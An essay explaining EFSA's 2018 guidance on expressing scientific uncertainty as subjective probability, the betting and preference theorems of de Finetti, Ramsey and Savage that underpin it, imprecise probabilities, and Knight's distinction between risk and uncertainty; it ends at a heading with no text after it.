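# Subjective probability in regulatory science and the precautionary case against it

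## EFSA's claim that any well-defined uncertainty can be given a probability

Subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Since 2018, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the European Union scientific advice on food, animal health and plant health, has asked its experts to report their uncertainty in this form wherever they can. These experts assess pesticides, additives, contaminants and crop pests, nearly always with incomplete evidence. EFSA holds that if a question is precise enough, an expert can in principle put a probability on the answer even when the evidence is incomplete.

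Critics such as the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling reply that regulators often face dangers whose likelihood nobody has grounds to state, whose definition people dispute, or which nobody has yet thought of. They argue that expressing this uncertainty as a number hides it from the officials who must decide whether to take precautions.

### Who assesses and who decides

Under the EU's General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, EFSA assesses risks and communicates about them, while the European Commission and the member states choose what measures to take. Writing as EFSA's Scientific Committee, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) defend this division on grounds of expertise in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. They argue that judging how uncertain a conclusion is requires scientists, but that deciding what to do about the uncertainty means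 weighing the science against economics, law and social values, which scientists have no special standing to do. They call the scientists assessors and the officials decision-makers.

Officials, not assessors, decide whether to take precautions. Article 7 of the General Food Law describes the precautionary principle, under which officials may take provisional measures when harm is possible but uncertain. So an assessor can report a 10% probability that people's intake of a contaminant exceeds the safe level, but has no authority to add that 10% is tolerable or that it calls for a temporary ban. EFSA holds that officials need to know what might happen and how likely it is, and that they then weigh provisional measures among other options. It does not offer probability as a substitute for precaution.

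### From the 2015 draft to the 2018 texts

EFSA had been urging its panels to examine uncertainty more systematically since 2006, at first only for estimates of what people eat. In June 2015 it released draft guidance covering all its work. EFSA's *Outcome of a public consultation on the draft Guidance document* records 288 comments from 33 interested parties, which staff sorted under 41 themes and answered in detail. The Committee on Toxicity, a British advisory body, praised the draft in its *COT response to the EFSA Consultation on a Draft Guidance Document* (2015) for balancing qualitative and quantitative methods, and called quantitative methods "desirable but not always possible".

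A revised draft appeared in March 2016, and over a trial year every EFSA panel and unit applied it to at least one real assessment. At the closing workshop, EFSA agreed to produce a much shorter text for daily use. In January 2018 it therefore published both the principles document, which gives the arguments, and a concise manual by the same committee, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018). EFSA made the guidance unconditional, so every assessment must address uncertainty, though assessors may choose their methods. According to EFSA's web overview, *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, the general scientific areas adopted the guidance from autumn 2018, and the work on regulated products was to follow over several years.

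The 2018 uncertainty guidance remains valid, according to the minutes of EFSA's *131st Plenary meeting* (2026). The Scientific Committee reached this preliminary conclusion in July 2026, when it reviewed its general guidance documents that were more than five years old. EFSA expects to publish, in spring 2027, the final list of documents to develop or revise.

### Two meanings of probability

Suppose 4 in every 100 adults in the EU take in more than 2 mg of some contaminant a day. That 4% is a frequency probability, the share of cases in which something occurs. It is a fact about the population and does not depend on who measures it.

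Nobody has measured every adult's intake, however, so assessors have to estimate the share from dietary surveys and food samples. They might conclude that there is less than a 10% probability that the true share is above 5%. The true share either is or is not above 5%, and the 10% is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly the assessors believe that it is. Benford and colleagues warn users of the guidance to apply EFSA's probability scale only to the assessors' uncertainty, never to the proportion of people affected.

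Some statisticians accept only the frequency meaning of probability, so they apply it to things that vary, such as body weight or the sample a survey draws, and not to gaps in knowledge. Benford and colleagues reject this restriction mainly because it leaves too much out. A food assessment may depend on a poorly run study or on an extrapolation from one population to another, and no frequency captures the resulting doubt. Subjective probability covers that doubt as well as doubt arising from variation. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage defined it formally in terms of bets, and their definition lets assessors apply the ordinary mathematics of probability to it.

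The drawback is that the probability depends on who gives it. Two competent experts with different knowledge may give different probabilities for the same question, and in EFSA's view neither need be wrong, since there is no single true uncertainty for them to find. A probability in an EFSA opinion therefore describes what a particular group believed at a particular point, given the evidence and time it had.

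### The claim and the study that would settle the question

In the principles document, Benford and colleagues summarize their claim as "Uncertainty can be quantified for all well-defined questions and quantities, using subjective probability". In the body of the text they add "in principle", which matters because they also accept that assessors will sometimes fail to produce a number.

In its 2015 consultation draft, EFSA wrote that "all well-defined uncertainties" could be quantified. An obvious objection is that many doubts are hard to define. A toxicologist may distrust a rat study for several reasons that blur into each other. Under the 2018 wording, only the question has to be well-defined, so the toxicologist can take all these doubts into account in a single judgement without separating them, for example about whether a stated daily dose causes liver damage in more than 1% of adults.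 EFSA now says that quantifying every source of uncertainty separately is neither possible nor necessary. It asks for a probability for the conclusion, taking into account as many of the identified doubts as possible.

EFSA considers a question well-defined if those involved can agree on an experiment, survey or procedure that would settle the answer for certain, even if nobody could carry it out. The mean body weight of the EU's population at a given moment qualifies because everyone can see what weighing all the inhabitants at once would mean, although no one could do it. Similarly, people can bet on the final score of a match but not on whether it will be a good game, because they could not agree afterwards on who had won the bet.

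Assessors test whether a draft question is well defined by going through it word by word. They replace words that are ambiguous ("high") or imply a decision ("safe", "negligible"), and they specify the population, place, time and conditions. A conclusion expressed only in words can also be given a probability once they rewrite it as a statement that is either true or false. For example, they could replace "the pest poses a serious threat to citrus", which is too vague to have a probability, with "the pest will be established in at least one EU country by 2030".

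Some properties that matter in food law are hard to define precisely enough to be given a probability. For example, no single observation shows that a substance is genotoxic (able to damage genetic material). EFSA therefore defines such properties by the official procedure for determining them, which specifies the data required and the criteria for interpreting those data. The question then becomes how the prescribed tests would turn out.

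Asking how the tests would turn out makes the question well-defined, but it may no longer be the question people were worried about. An assessor could be 99% sure of the test results and much less sure whether the substance harms people. Benford and colleagues acknowledge that once decision-makers have accepted a well-defined question as a suitable basis for their decision, doubts about its relevance fall outside the assessors' task. If officials facing an EU-wide decision agree to rely on an assessment of a few member states, the reported probability covers only those states, and nobody estimates how different the others might be. Uncertainty about how to frame the question is also outside EFSA's remit. EFSA's claim avoids counterexamples partly because the hardest cases go back to officials before any assessor has to give a probability.

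Benford and colleagues concede that subjective probability is inappropriate for a question that nobody manages to define, but they doubt that any kind of scientific assessment would be appropriate either.

### Three further limits

EFSA's experts can give a probability with little data, reasoning from related substances or general knowledge, but they cannot give one with no relevant evidence at all. EFSA adds that they could not draw any scientific conclusion in that case either, so a critic's objection that evidence may be totally absent applies to every kind of expert advice, not only to numerical probabilities.

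EFSA's probabilities do not cover unknown unknowns, the possibilities and gaps in knowledge that assessors are unaware of. EFSA states on its website that these can never be quantified. Every probability it publishes therefore expresses what the experts believe on the unstated assumption that they have overlooked nothing important. Because this assumption applies to all scientific advice, assessors need not repeat it in each report. They leave decision-makers to remember it, and perhaps to treat a novel technology differently from a substance with a long history of research.

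The last limit is that assessors may be unable to make any quantitative judgement about one or more of the uncertainties, even with a well-defined question and some evidence. Under the guidance, assessors who feel very unsure test this by starting with the full probability range, from 0 to 100%, and ruling out the parts they do not find credible. If they cannot rule out any of it, they must report the answer as inconclusive or unknown.

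An approximate probability is one given as a range, so "between 0 and 100%" technically counts, and it is always correct. EFSA could have used this range to defend its claim against every failure, but to its credit it treats the range as uninformative. It claims that experts can in theory give a probability for any well-defined uncertainty, and admits that real experts sometimes cannot. The claim is therefore not refuted when a panel gives up. Nor is it evidence that the probabilities panels do produce are good ones.

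### Why EFSA prefers numbers

One reason is that people interpret words differently. "Unlikely" may mean one chance in three to one reader and one in fifty to another, and Benford and colleagues say such differences have been demonstrated repeatedly. EFSA's website is an unintended example, since it still carries text from the drafting period, with an older version of the probability scale than the one in the 2018 guidance.

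| Term | 2018 guidance | EFSA's website |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | (no such term) |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% | 1–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| Almost impossible | 0–1% | (no such term) |

A harm that is "extremely unlikely" has a probability of at most 1% on the website's scale but up to 5% under the guidance. To prevent this confusion, the guidance requires the range in brackets beside the word. The discrepancy is an argument against undefined words that is hard to rebut, but it does not show that the experts have a probability to report.

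Verbal labels also tend to imply a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. "No concern" means both that harm is improbable and that its probability is low enough to accept, and it is not the assessors' role to decide what is acceptable.

Another reason is that decisions often depend on comparing quantities. If the estimated exposure to a substance is 10 and the estimated safe dose is 20, in the same units, an official still needs to know whether the true exposure could be above the true safe dose. The official also needs to know how probable that is, and a note that uncertainty is "moderate" does not help.

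EFSA also argues that somebody has to make the judgement anyway. If assessors provide a best estimate with a few words of caution, the official who acts on it must decide, perhaps without noticing, how far off the estimate might be. Benford and colleagues conclude that a quantitative judgement is in effect unavoidable and that the people who understand the evidence should make it. This is probably the strongest of EFSA's reasons, but it assumes that the decision depends on how likely the harm is. An official who follows a rule of acting on the mere possibility of serious harm would dispute that.

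Numbers also help within the expert group. Two toxicologists can sign a report that describes the uncertainty as "low" when one has 2% in mind and the other 20%. Asking them for figures reveals the disagreement, so they can argue about its causes.

Finally, assessors can calculate with numbers, which is useful because people are poor at combining uncertainties in their heads. In an example from the guidance, assessors judge that there is less than a 10% probability that the concentration of a substance in a food exceeds 10 mg/kg, and less than a 5% probability that consumption of the food exceeds 0.2 kg a day. Intake is concentration multiplied by consumption, so it can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day only if at least one of the two factors exceeds its limit. The probability of that is no greater than the sum of the two probabilities, so the probability that intake exceeds 2 mg a day is less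 than 15%. The result holds even if the two uncertainties are connected, for instance because both estimates rest on the same flawed survey.

The inputs in that example are bounds, which EFSA accepts. While the guidance was being drafted and tested, one objection was that exact figures imply more precision than expert judgement has. EFSA replies that assessors can give a range and widen it where the evidence is thin. A bound is often enough for the decision. If officials will accept anything under 5%, for example, assessors can answer "less than 5%" without being more exact.

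### Practical certainty

Food law often refers to the need to "ensure" protection, and for many products officials want a plain statement that the product is or is not safe. Both seem at odds with giving a probability. EFSA reconciles them with its claim through "practical certainty", a probability close enough to 0 or 100% for the decision at hand. If decision-makers have agreed on what level counts and the assessors reach it, the assessors can state their conclusion without qualification and put the probability in the body of the report or an annex. If they do not reach it, they either give the probability or report that they cannot conclude.

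The guidance does not specify how much certainty is enough. That depends on the options and their costs and benefits, so decision-makers have to judge it. Benford and colleagues acknowledge that officials often cannot name a figure in advance. When they cannot, assessors can report results at several levels of certainty and let the officials choose later.

Much of EFSA's routine work does not produce an explicit probability. Assessments of regulated products mostly follow standard procedures with a built-in allowance for uncertainty. A common allowance is to divide the dose that proved harmless in animals by 100, to cover differences between species and between people. If assessors check a case and find nothing unusual about it, they may rely on the procedure without quantifying the uncertainty, so the probability for that product remains implicit. EFSA wants whoever draws up or reviews such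 a procedure to test how much protection it gives.

### What assessors must report about the rest

Assessors will still have some uncertainties that they have identified but cannot include in their probability. EFSA calls these unquantified uncertainties. The report must list each one beside the probability and state where it arises, what causes it, why the assessors could not quantify it, what they assumed about it, and what research might reduce it.

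Assessors must not say how much an unquantified uncertainty matters, so they cannot use words such as "minor", "large", "likely" or "negligible" to describe it. Benford and colleagues argue that an expert who is willing to call a doubt minor can evidently say something about its size, and should therefore include it in the probability, at least roughly. Only a doubt about which the expert can say nothing, even approximately, belongs on the list.

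EFSA's model for this kind of reporting is its 2008 statement on melamine, an industrial chemical that had turned up in Chinese milk products. The assessors calculated that people would exceed the tolerable daily intake in a high-consumption scenario. They said they did not know whether this scenario could occur in Europe, and they did not call it remote or plausible.

When uncertainty is left over in this way, the headline probability holds only if the assumptions do. Suppose assessors give a 2% probability of harm on the assumption that a pesticide does not build up in soil, but can say nothing about whether it does. The overall probability of harm is 2% times the probability that the assumption is true, plus the probability of harm if it is false times the probability that it is false. The assessors have given only the 2%, so the overall probability could be well under 2% or close to 100%.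 Benford and colleagues recognise this difficulty and tell assessors to consider in such cases whether to offer the conditional conclusion at all or to report that the assessment is inconclusive.

Officials who receive a list of unquantified uncertainties from assessors can ignore an item, pay for research or take precautionary action. Whichever they choose implies some view of how big the problem is. EFSA's committee admits that assessors would generally be better placed to form that view, which is why it presses them so hard to keep the list short.

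## How betting defines a subjective probability, and what that proves

When an assessor reports a 30% probability of harm that isn't based on a frequency, the probability must be defined some other way. Benford and colleagues rely on the betting definition of the Italian mathematician de Finetti and the American statistician Savage. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the same idea in 1926.

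The people who receive a subjective probability need its definition as much as the people who produce it. Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, object that the uncertainty guidelines for the UN climate panel's authors never defined probability, so policymakers could not tell whether ten climate scientists meant ten different things by it.

### Prices, preferences and urns

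De Finetti starts with a ticket that pays €1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the event is "harm", defined as a positive result in an agreed study of a pesticide. An assessor must name the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If she names €0.30, her probability of harm is 0.30. A buyer at that price gains €0.70 if there is harm and loses €0.30 if there is not. The expected gain equals the expected loss when the probability of harm is 0.30, because 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.70 × 0.30.

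She names the price before someone else decides whether she will buy or sell. If she knew she would be buying, she could name a low price, and if she knew she would be selling, a high one. Because she doesn't know, it is safest for her to name the price she thinks is fair.

Rougier and Crucifix give climate advisers a simpler version. Someone whose probability for a statement is *p* would stake up to £*p* to receive £1 if the statement is true. They suggest asking any expert who offers a probability whether he would take the bet, since "the answer could be very revealing". They admit that not everyone finds the definition compelling, and they treat it as a fallback rather than a test that every probability must pass.

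Bets for money are a crude measure of belief, because an extra euro means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people dislike gambling whatever the odds. Ramsey therefore looked for a method that does not assume each extra euro matters equally to a person. Richard Bradley sets out the steps in order in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*.

Ramsey first needs a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin in another room landed heads. She then considers two bets. One gives her a holiday if the coin landed heads and a book if it did not, and the other swaps the prizes. If she prefers the holiday to the book but does not mind which bet she gets, Ramsey takes her to believe in heads to degree one half. If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would want the holiday attached to heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes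 to Frank Ramsey* gives the derivation.

The coin can now measure how much she values other things, on a scale where the book is worth 0 and the holiday is worth 1. If she is indifferent between a weekend trip for certain and a gamble that gives her the holiday on heads and the book on tails, the trip is worth 0.5. Repeating this step divides the scale as finely as needed. If she is indifferent between an outcome worth 0.3 for certain and a gamble that gives her the holiday if the pesticide is harmful and the book if it is not, her degree of belief in harm is 0.3.

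Ramsey's short 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Three years earlier, he had treated subjective probability as the strength of a feeling, revealed by a person's choices.

An easier method for working assessors is to compare the question with a device whose probabilities everyone understands. Benford and colleagues mention coins and dice, and an urn allows finer gradations. The assessor chooses between a prize if the pesticide is harmful and the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She chooses the urn if 80 balls are red, and the bet on harm if only 5 are. Someone then varies the number of red balls until she has no preference. If that happens at 30, her probability of harm is 30%. Because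 the prize is the same on both sides, her attitude to money largely stops affecting the result. The risk researcher Terje Aven rejects the betting interpretation but keeps this comparison.

EFSA's claim about well-defined questions follows from the definition. Whenever a bet on a question could be settled, it makes sense to ask an assessor what the ticket is worth, and her answer is a probability. The definition does not, however, give her good grounds for that answer.

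### The seller who loses whatever happens

Suppose the assessor prices a €1 ticket on "harm" at €0.30 and a €1 ticket on "no harm" at €0.60. Neither price is unreasonable on its own. She is willing to sell at both prices, so a buyer takes both tickets.

| What happens | She receives | She pays out | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | €0.90 | €1.00 | −€0.10 |
| No harm | €0.90 | €1.00 | −€0.10 |

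She lost €0.10 regardless of the truth about the pesticide, because the two tickets are together worth exactly €1 and she sold them for €0.90. To avoid a sure loss, her prices must add up to €1. Had they added up to €1.10, the other party would have sold her both tickets, and she would again have lost €0.10.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. An opponent can make another from events that cannot both happen. If she prices "mild harm" at €0.20, "severe harm" at €0.10 and "mild or severe harm" at €0.25, the opponent sells her the two separate tickets for €0.30 and buys the combined one from her for €0.25. If either kind of harm occurs, she collects €1 on one ticket and pays out €1 on the combined one. If neither occurs, no ticket pays, so in both cases she loses the €0.05 difference in price.

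The coherence theorem generalises these examples. Prices for €1 tickets are coherent, meaning that no combination of bets guarantees a loss, exactly when they satisfy three conditions:

1. No price is negative.
2. A ticket on something certain costs €1.
3. If two events cannot both happen, a ticket on "one or the other" costs the sum of their separate prices.

These conditions are the ordinary axioms of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that obeying the axioms is enough to avoid a sure loss, at least where the number of bets is finite. Without their half of the theorem, the argument would give no reason to obey the axioms, since people who did might be just as exposed to a sure loss.

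A Dutch book causes a loss only if somebody places the bets and settles them. A toxicologist on an EFSA panel will not meet a bookmaker and can always decline to bet, so it is fair to ask why the possibility of such a loss should matter. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that an opponent who took the other side of each bet would give the incoherent person a guaranteed gain. He calls this the "Czech Book", and it seems to be as good a reason for incoherence as the Dutch book is against it. Hájek repairs the Dutch book argument by assuming that people accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider exactly fair.

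A better defence is that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency, as Ramsey and de Finetti both held, whether or not anyone loses money. The assessor who sells the pair of tickets for €0.90 values a certain euro at 90 cents when it is split between two tickets and at 100 cents when it comes in one piece. The sure loss makes this contradiction easy to see. A report to an official would contain the same kind of contradiction if it put the probability of harm at 30% in one chapter and the probability of no harm at 60% in another. The second figure implies a 40% probability of harm, although the evidence is the same.

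No one can be fully coherent, though, because strict coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet. A modeller who has not run a long calculation may sensibly be 80% sure that its result will exceed a threshold. She is technically incoherent, because the inputs already fix the answer, but it would be absurd to tell her to pick 0% or 100% before running it. Coherence is better understood as a standard for catching and correcting contradictions than as a test that rational people always pass.

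### Savage's theorem

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts with a person's preferences among acts and does not use prices. An act is anything whose outcome depends on facts the person does not know, such as approving the pesticide or buying a ticket. Savage set out seven axioms for these preferences and derived the probabilities from them.

The first axiom requires completeness, which means that the person can rank any two acts, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. It also requires that the rankings contain no cycles.

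The second, the sure-thing principle, requires her to choose between two acts without considering circumstances in which they have the same result. If two spraying rules have identical effects in a dry summer, her choice between them should depend only on their effects in a wet one. Many people violate this principle in an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

Two more axioms separate belief from value. If she prefers €10 to €5, she must do so whether or not the pesticide is harmful. Suppose she would also rather win €10 if the pesticide is harmful than if it rains tomorrow. She must then make the same choice when the prize is €1,000. Savage can therefore infer from her choice that she thinks harm more likely than rain.

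So far this gives only an order of likelihood, and a further axiom turns the order into numbers. Roughly, it must be possible to divide the ways the world could be into events so improbable that changing what happens in any one of them would never reverse a definite preference. A run of 20 coin tosses does this, because each particular sequence has a probability of about one in a million. The person can find her probability of harm as exactly as she likes by comparing harm with larger and larger collections of sequences. This is the same method as the urn, with about a million sequences in place of the balls. One of the other two axioms rules out indifference between all outcomes, and the other deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes.

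Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates behaves as if she had a single probability for every event and a numerical utility for every outcome, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. Savage derived these numbers without assuming them, which is why the theorem impressed statisticians more than any argument about bookmakers.

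The uniqueness depends on the assumption that outcomes keep their value whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose she believes harm is 30% likely, but a euro would be worth only half as much to her if the pesticide did harm. Her fair price for the harm ticket would then be about €0.18, the same as for somebody who put harm at 18% and valued money the same either way. This matters to EFSA because its assessors are supposed to leave value judgements to officials. If they inferred a probability from whether they would approve the pesticide themselves, their views on farming and wildlife would affect the number. Small artificial bets, or urns, avoid most of that influence.

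### What the arithmetic adds

The axioms justify the addition in EFSA's intake example, and the same rule applies when assessors compare exposure with a safe dose. Suppose they judge that there is at most a 5% probability that exposure to a substance exceeds 15 units, and at most a 10% probability that the safe dose is below 15 units. Officials want to know the probability that exposure exceeds the safe dose.

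If exposure is no more than 15 and the safe dose is no less than 15, exposure cannot exceed the safe dose. It can do so only if at least one of the two judgements fails. Writing A for "exposure is above 15" and B for "the safe dose is below 15", the axioms give

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term cannot be negative, so the answer is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. As with intake, the two doubts need not be independent. With the probabilities at their limits, independence would give 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%, and if A could happen only when B did, the figure would be 10%. Not knowing how the doubts are connected therefore makes very little difference here.

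The rule goes back to George Boole in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet developed it in the twentieth century. Benford and colleagues apply it to one-year-olds eating chocolate made with contaminated milk powder. Their calculation uses the highest melamine concentration, the highest share of milk powder in the chocolate, the largest daily portion and the lowest body weight. They allow probabilities of 3.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 2%, respectively, that the true values are worse than the ones they chose. These probabilities add up to 10%, so the chance that the worst-case intake exceeds 18.8 mg per kg of body weight is no more than 10%.

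The bound is safe but loose. Benford and colleagues ran a full simulation from the distributions behind those four percentages, which gave a probability of only 2.5% for an intake above 14.8 mg. The simulation needs a complete distribution for each input and an assumption about how the inputs are related, which are hard for unsure experts to provide. But the simple rule becomes useless when it combines many weak judgements. Ten inputs with a 10% doubt each give a bound of 100%, whereas assuming independence would give 65%.

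A calculation can also be correct and fail to answer the question. In Sahlin's *Exercise 19. Food safety assessment with uncertainty analysis*, a university teaching case on arsenic in food, officials wanted to know whether a high consumer's exposure was below the reference point for skin cancer. Sahlin supposes that experts are 95% certain that the reference point is above 0.062 micrograms per kg of body weight a day, and 90% certain that the exposure is below 0.33. The doubts again add up to 15%. But 0.33 is about 5.3 times 0.062, so it follows only that exposure is less than 5.3 times the reference point, with a probability of at least 85%.

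The earlier calculation gave a useful answer because both judgements referred to the same figure of 15 units. Sahlin suggests planning the judgements this way. If officials require 90% certainty, the assessors can split the remaining 10% between the two expert groups, ask each for a cautious figure it is 95% sure of, and check whether the cautious exposure is still below the cautious reference point. In the arsenic case, a simulation put the probability that exposure was below the reference point at only 30%, so the assessment is inconclusive.

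### Coherent people can be wrong, and can disagree

An assessor who puts the probability of harm at 1% and of no harm at 99% is coherent, and so is a colleague who reverses the figures. An astrologer who takes probabilities from the position of Saturn is also coherent, provided they add up. The theorems constrain how a person's probabilities relate to one another, but not how they relate to pesticides. If the 5% in the exposure calculation should have been 20%, the arithmetic that gives 15% is still valid.

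The only way to tell whether an expert's probabilities are accurate is to compare them with outcomes. Over many settled questions, events that a good forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Without such a record, officials may choose experts on other grounds. Rougier and Crucifix worry that a climate scientist who honestly gives very wide ranges will lose the job to one who advertises small uncertainty as a sign of expertise.

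Nor does coherence make experts agree. Suppose one thinks harm 30% likely and another 5%, and both accept that a certain test comes out positive for 80% of harmful substances and 20% of harmless ones. The test is positive. The first expert's new probability is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 63%.

The same formula takes the second to 17%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. After five independent positive tests, both would be above 98%, so shared evidence does bring people's opinions together if there is enough of it and they agree on how strong it is. Food assessors often have only one or two studies and argue about how far to trust them. Their starting opinions then matter a great deal, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one over the other.

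### Tickets that nobody will ever pay out on

De Finetti defines probability by what a betting ticket is worth, and a ticket is worth something only if it might pay out. Bets on many of EFSA's questions have no prospect of being settled. For example, nobody will give a suspected toxin to thousands of people for decades to find out how many develop liver disease. Other questions will be answered too late for the people who bet, such as Rougier and Crucifix's example of the highest water level in the Thames Estuary in 2100.

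EFSA's test for a well-defined question allows for this, because the study that would settle the bet need not be feasible. The assessor has to imagine that the study is done and the winner is paid. This is enough to give her probability a meaning, but the bet no longer gives her an incentive to answer carefully, because she loses no money by being careless and nobody will ever find out.

Real bets would not restore the discipline if their prices did not measure degrees of belief. Suppose an assessor thinks a substance is 10% likely to be harmful. She expects an 80% chance that researchers will establish harm within ten years if it exists, since illness attracts attention, but only a 20% chance that they will establish harmlessness if the substance is harmless. She buys a ticket that pays €1 if harm is established and refunds her money if the question is still open after ten years. By her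 estimates, there is an 8% chance that researchers will establish harm and an 18% chance that they will establish harmlessness, so the fair price is 0.08 / 0.26, or about €0.31. This is about three times the €0.10 that would match her degree of belief, because the refund makes the price depend only on the cases in which researchers settle the question.

The urn comparison has the same problem. The urn pays today, while the ticket on harm may never pay, so a sensible person would prefer the urn even if she thought the two equally likely. The assessor therefore has to imagine that an all-knowing referee will announce the answer at once. People can imagine this, and it is hardly stranger than other assumptions in science. But if nobody will ever settle the question, we cannot use the bet to check whether an assessor who says 30% believes it, even though the betting definition makes clear what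 30% means.

### Whether a rational person must have one exact number

Savage's theorem yields a single probability because its first axiom, completeness, requires a person to rank every pair of acts. One can at least argue that the other axioms rule out some kind of muddled thinking, but completeness rules out having no opinion. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of whether the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might offer a probability of 0.75, but would struggle to explain why it should not be 0.7497.

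Suppose the assessor would rather bet on harm than on drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls, but would rather bet on the urn if it had 45. She cannot say which bet she prefers for numbers in between. The philosopher Mark Kaplan points out that such indecision differs from indifference, which is a judgement that two things are equally good. His distinction answers a defender of completeness who might say that she is indifferent between the bets.

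Adding one red ball to an urn that holds 30 can distinguish indifference from an inability to choose. If she was indifferent at 30, the extra ball would make her prefer the urn. If she still cannot choose at 31, and at 32, she was never indifferent, and no single number describes her opinion.

Behaviourists answer that she must eventually choose, and that whatever she picks counts as her preference. Officials have to choose too, since leaving a pesticide on the market is also a choice. But a forced choice may be arbitrary. If she picks harm over the 30-ball urn today and the urn over harm tomorrow, having learned nothing in between, neither choice is much evidence of what she believes.

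A stronger argument for completeness is that without it she could end up worse off after a series of choices. She holds a ticket on the urn with 31 red balls. She has no preference between that and a ticket on harm, so she agrees to swap. She has no preference between harm and the urn with 30 red balls either, so she swaps again and now holds a ticket plainly worse than her first. She can prevent this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap. Her choices then depend on her past, which some decision theorists dislike, but this hardly seems irrational, and people selling a house often do the same.

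Kaplan goes further and argues that having exact probabilities is sometimes a mistake. A person with a complete set of preferences has a precise probability for every hypothesis, even when the evidence is thin, and Kaplan thinks that person is then "not giving evidence its due". Both sides accept precision as some kind of ideal. Defenders of exact probabilities think people fall short of it only because they cannot compute or examine their own minds well enough. Their opponents think that even someone with unlimited powers of thought might have no exact probability if the evidence was poor, just as nobody could work out the contents of an urn from one glimpse of it.

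The sure-loss argument cannot settle this in favour of exact numbers, because it assumes them. The seller in the example lost money only because she had to both buy and sell at her stated prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities, de Finetti in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Someone who would do neither cannot be forced into a sure loss in this way. Completeness therefore looks like a mathematical convenience, and the theorems do not show that a rational assessor must satisfy it.

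The statistician Peter Walley, following C. A. B. Smith, built a theory without that assumption. The highest price at which a person would buy a ticket is her lower probability, and the lowest price at which she would sell it is her upper probability. Suppose the assessor's €0.30 for "harm" and €0.60 for "no harm" are only the most she would pay. Buying the "no harm" ticket for €0.60 has the same result, whether or not harm occurs, as selling the "harm" ticket for €0.40. Her lower and upper probabilities of harm are therefore 30% and 40%, and the two prices that guaranteed her a loss as a seller are coherent as buying prices. Under Walley's version of the theorem, buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest values in some set of ordinary probabilities, here all those that put harm between 30% and 40%. This version requires less of people than de Finetti's theorem and justifies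 nearly the same arithmetic, including the sum that gave 15% for exposure.

EFSA agrees with Walley on this. It accepts probability ranges from assessors who cannot be more exact. Benford and colleagues acknowledge that traditional subjectivists, who use only precise probabilities, would not accept them. A case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes the approach as subjective Bayesian, generalised to imprecise probabilities.

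Because EFSA accepts ranges, it does not have to defend completeness, but the theorems also give its claim weaker support. An assessor who would pay nothing for the ticket on harm, and would not sell it for less than the full €1, is coherent by Walley's standard. Her range is 0–100%, which EFSA treats as no answer. To narrow it to a range that an official can use, she needs to know something about the pesticide, and followers of the economist Frank Knight doubt that regulators always know enough.

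## Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight wrote *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to explain why some firms earn a profit when competition should push prices down to costs. He attributed these profits to a kind of uncertainty that firms cannot measure. The book is about business, not regulation, but critics of probability in risk assessment usually trace their argument back to it.

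### Champagne bottles and new factories

Knight's example of a measurable danger is the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer who fills thousands of bottles loses a nearly constant share of them, so he adds the loss to his price like any other cost. Fire insurance works the same way. Nobody can tell whether a particular house will burn, but a company that covers many houses can work out its yearly losses and divide them among the owners. All competitors can make the same calculation, so nobody earns a profit from it.

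A manufacturer considering enlarging his factory can estimate costs and demand, but he has no large set of similar factories in similar circumstances from which to count how often such expansions fail. Knight admits that one could compile statistics on factory extensions by defining "similar" loosely enough, but he finds it hard to imagine anyone acting on them.

Knight sorted probabilities by their source. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the shape of the die, and an insurer can work out the chance of a fire by counting past fires. Knight called these "a priori" and "statistical" probability, and used "risk" for both. A manufacturer with no valid basis for grouping his case with others has only an "estimate", and Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for that situation.

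Knight describes a manufacturer who forms the best estimate he can and is then likely to judge how probable it is that the estimate is right. Knight says this second judgement takes the form of a fraction. He denies only that the fraction measures anything outside the manufacturer's mind, and he considers it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. Knight's manufacturer therefore does assign a probability, although people today usually take Knightian uncertainty to mean that someone can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities.

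Knight also treated the distinction as a matter of degree. No two houses are exactly alike, so even the fire insurer's figure involves some judgement. At the other extreme, he doubted that anyone faces a case with no basis for comparison. A toxicologist who judges a new pesticide partly from what is known about related chemicals is somewhere between the insurer and the manufacturer.

### "We simply do not know"

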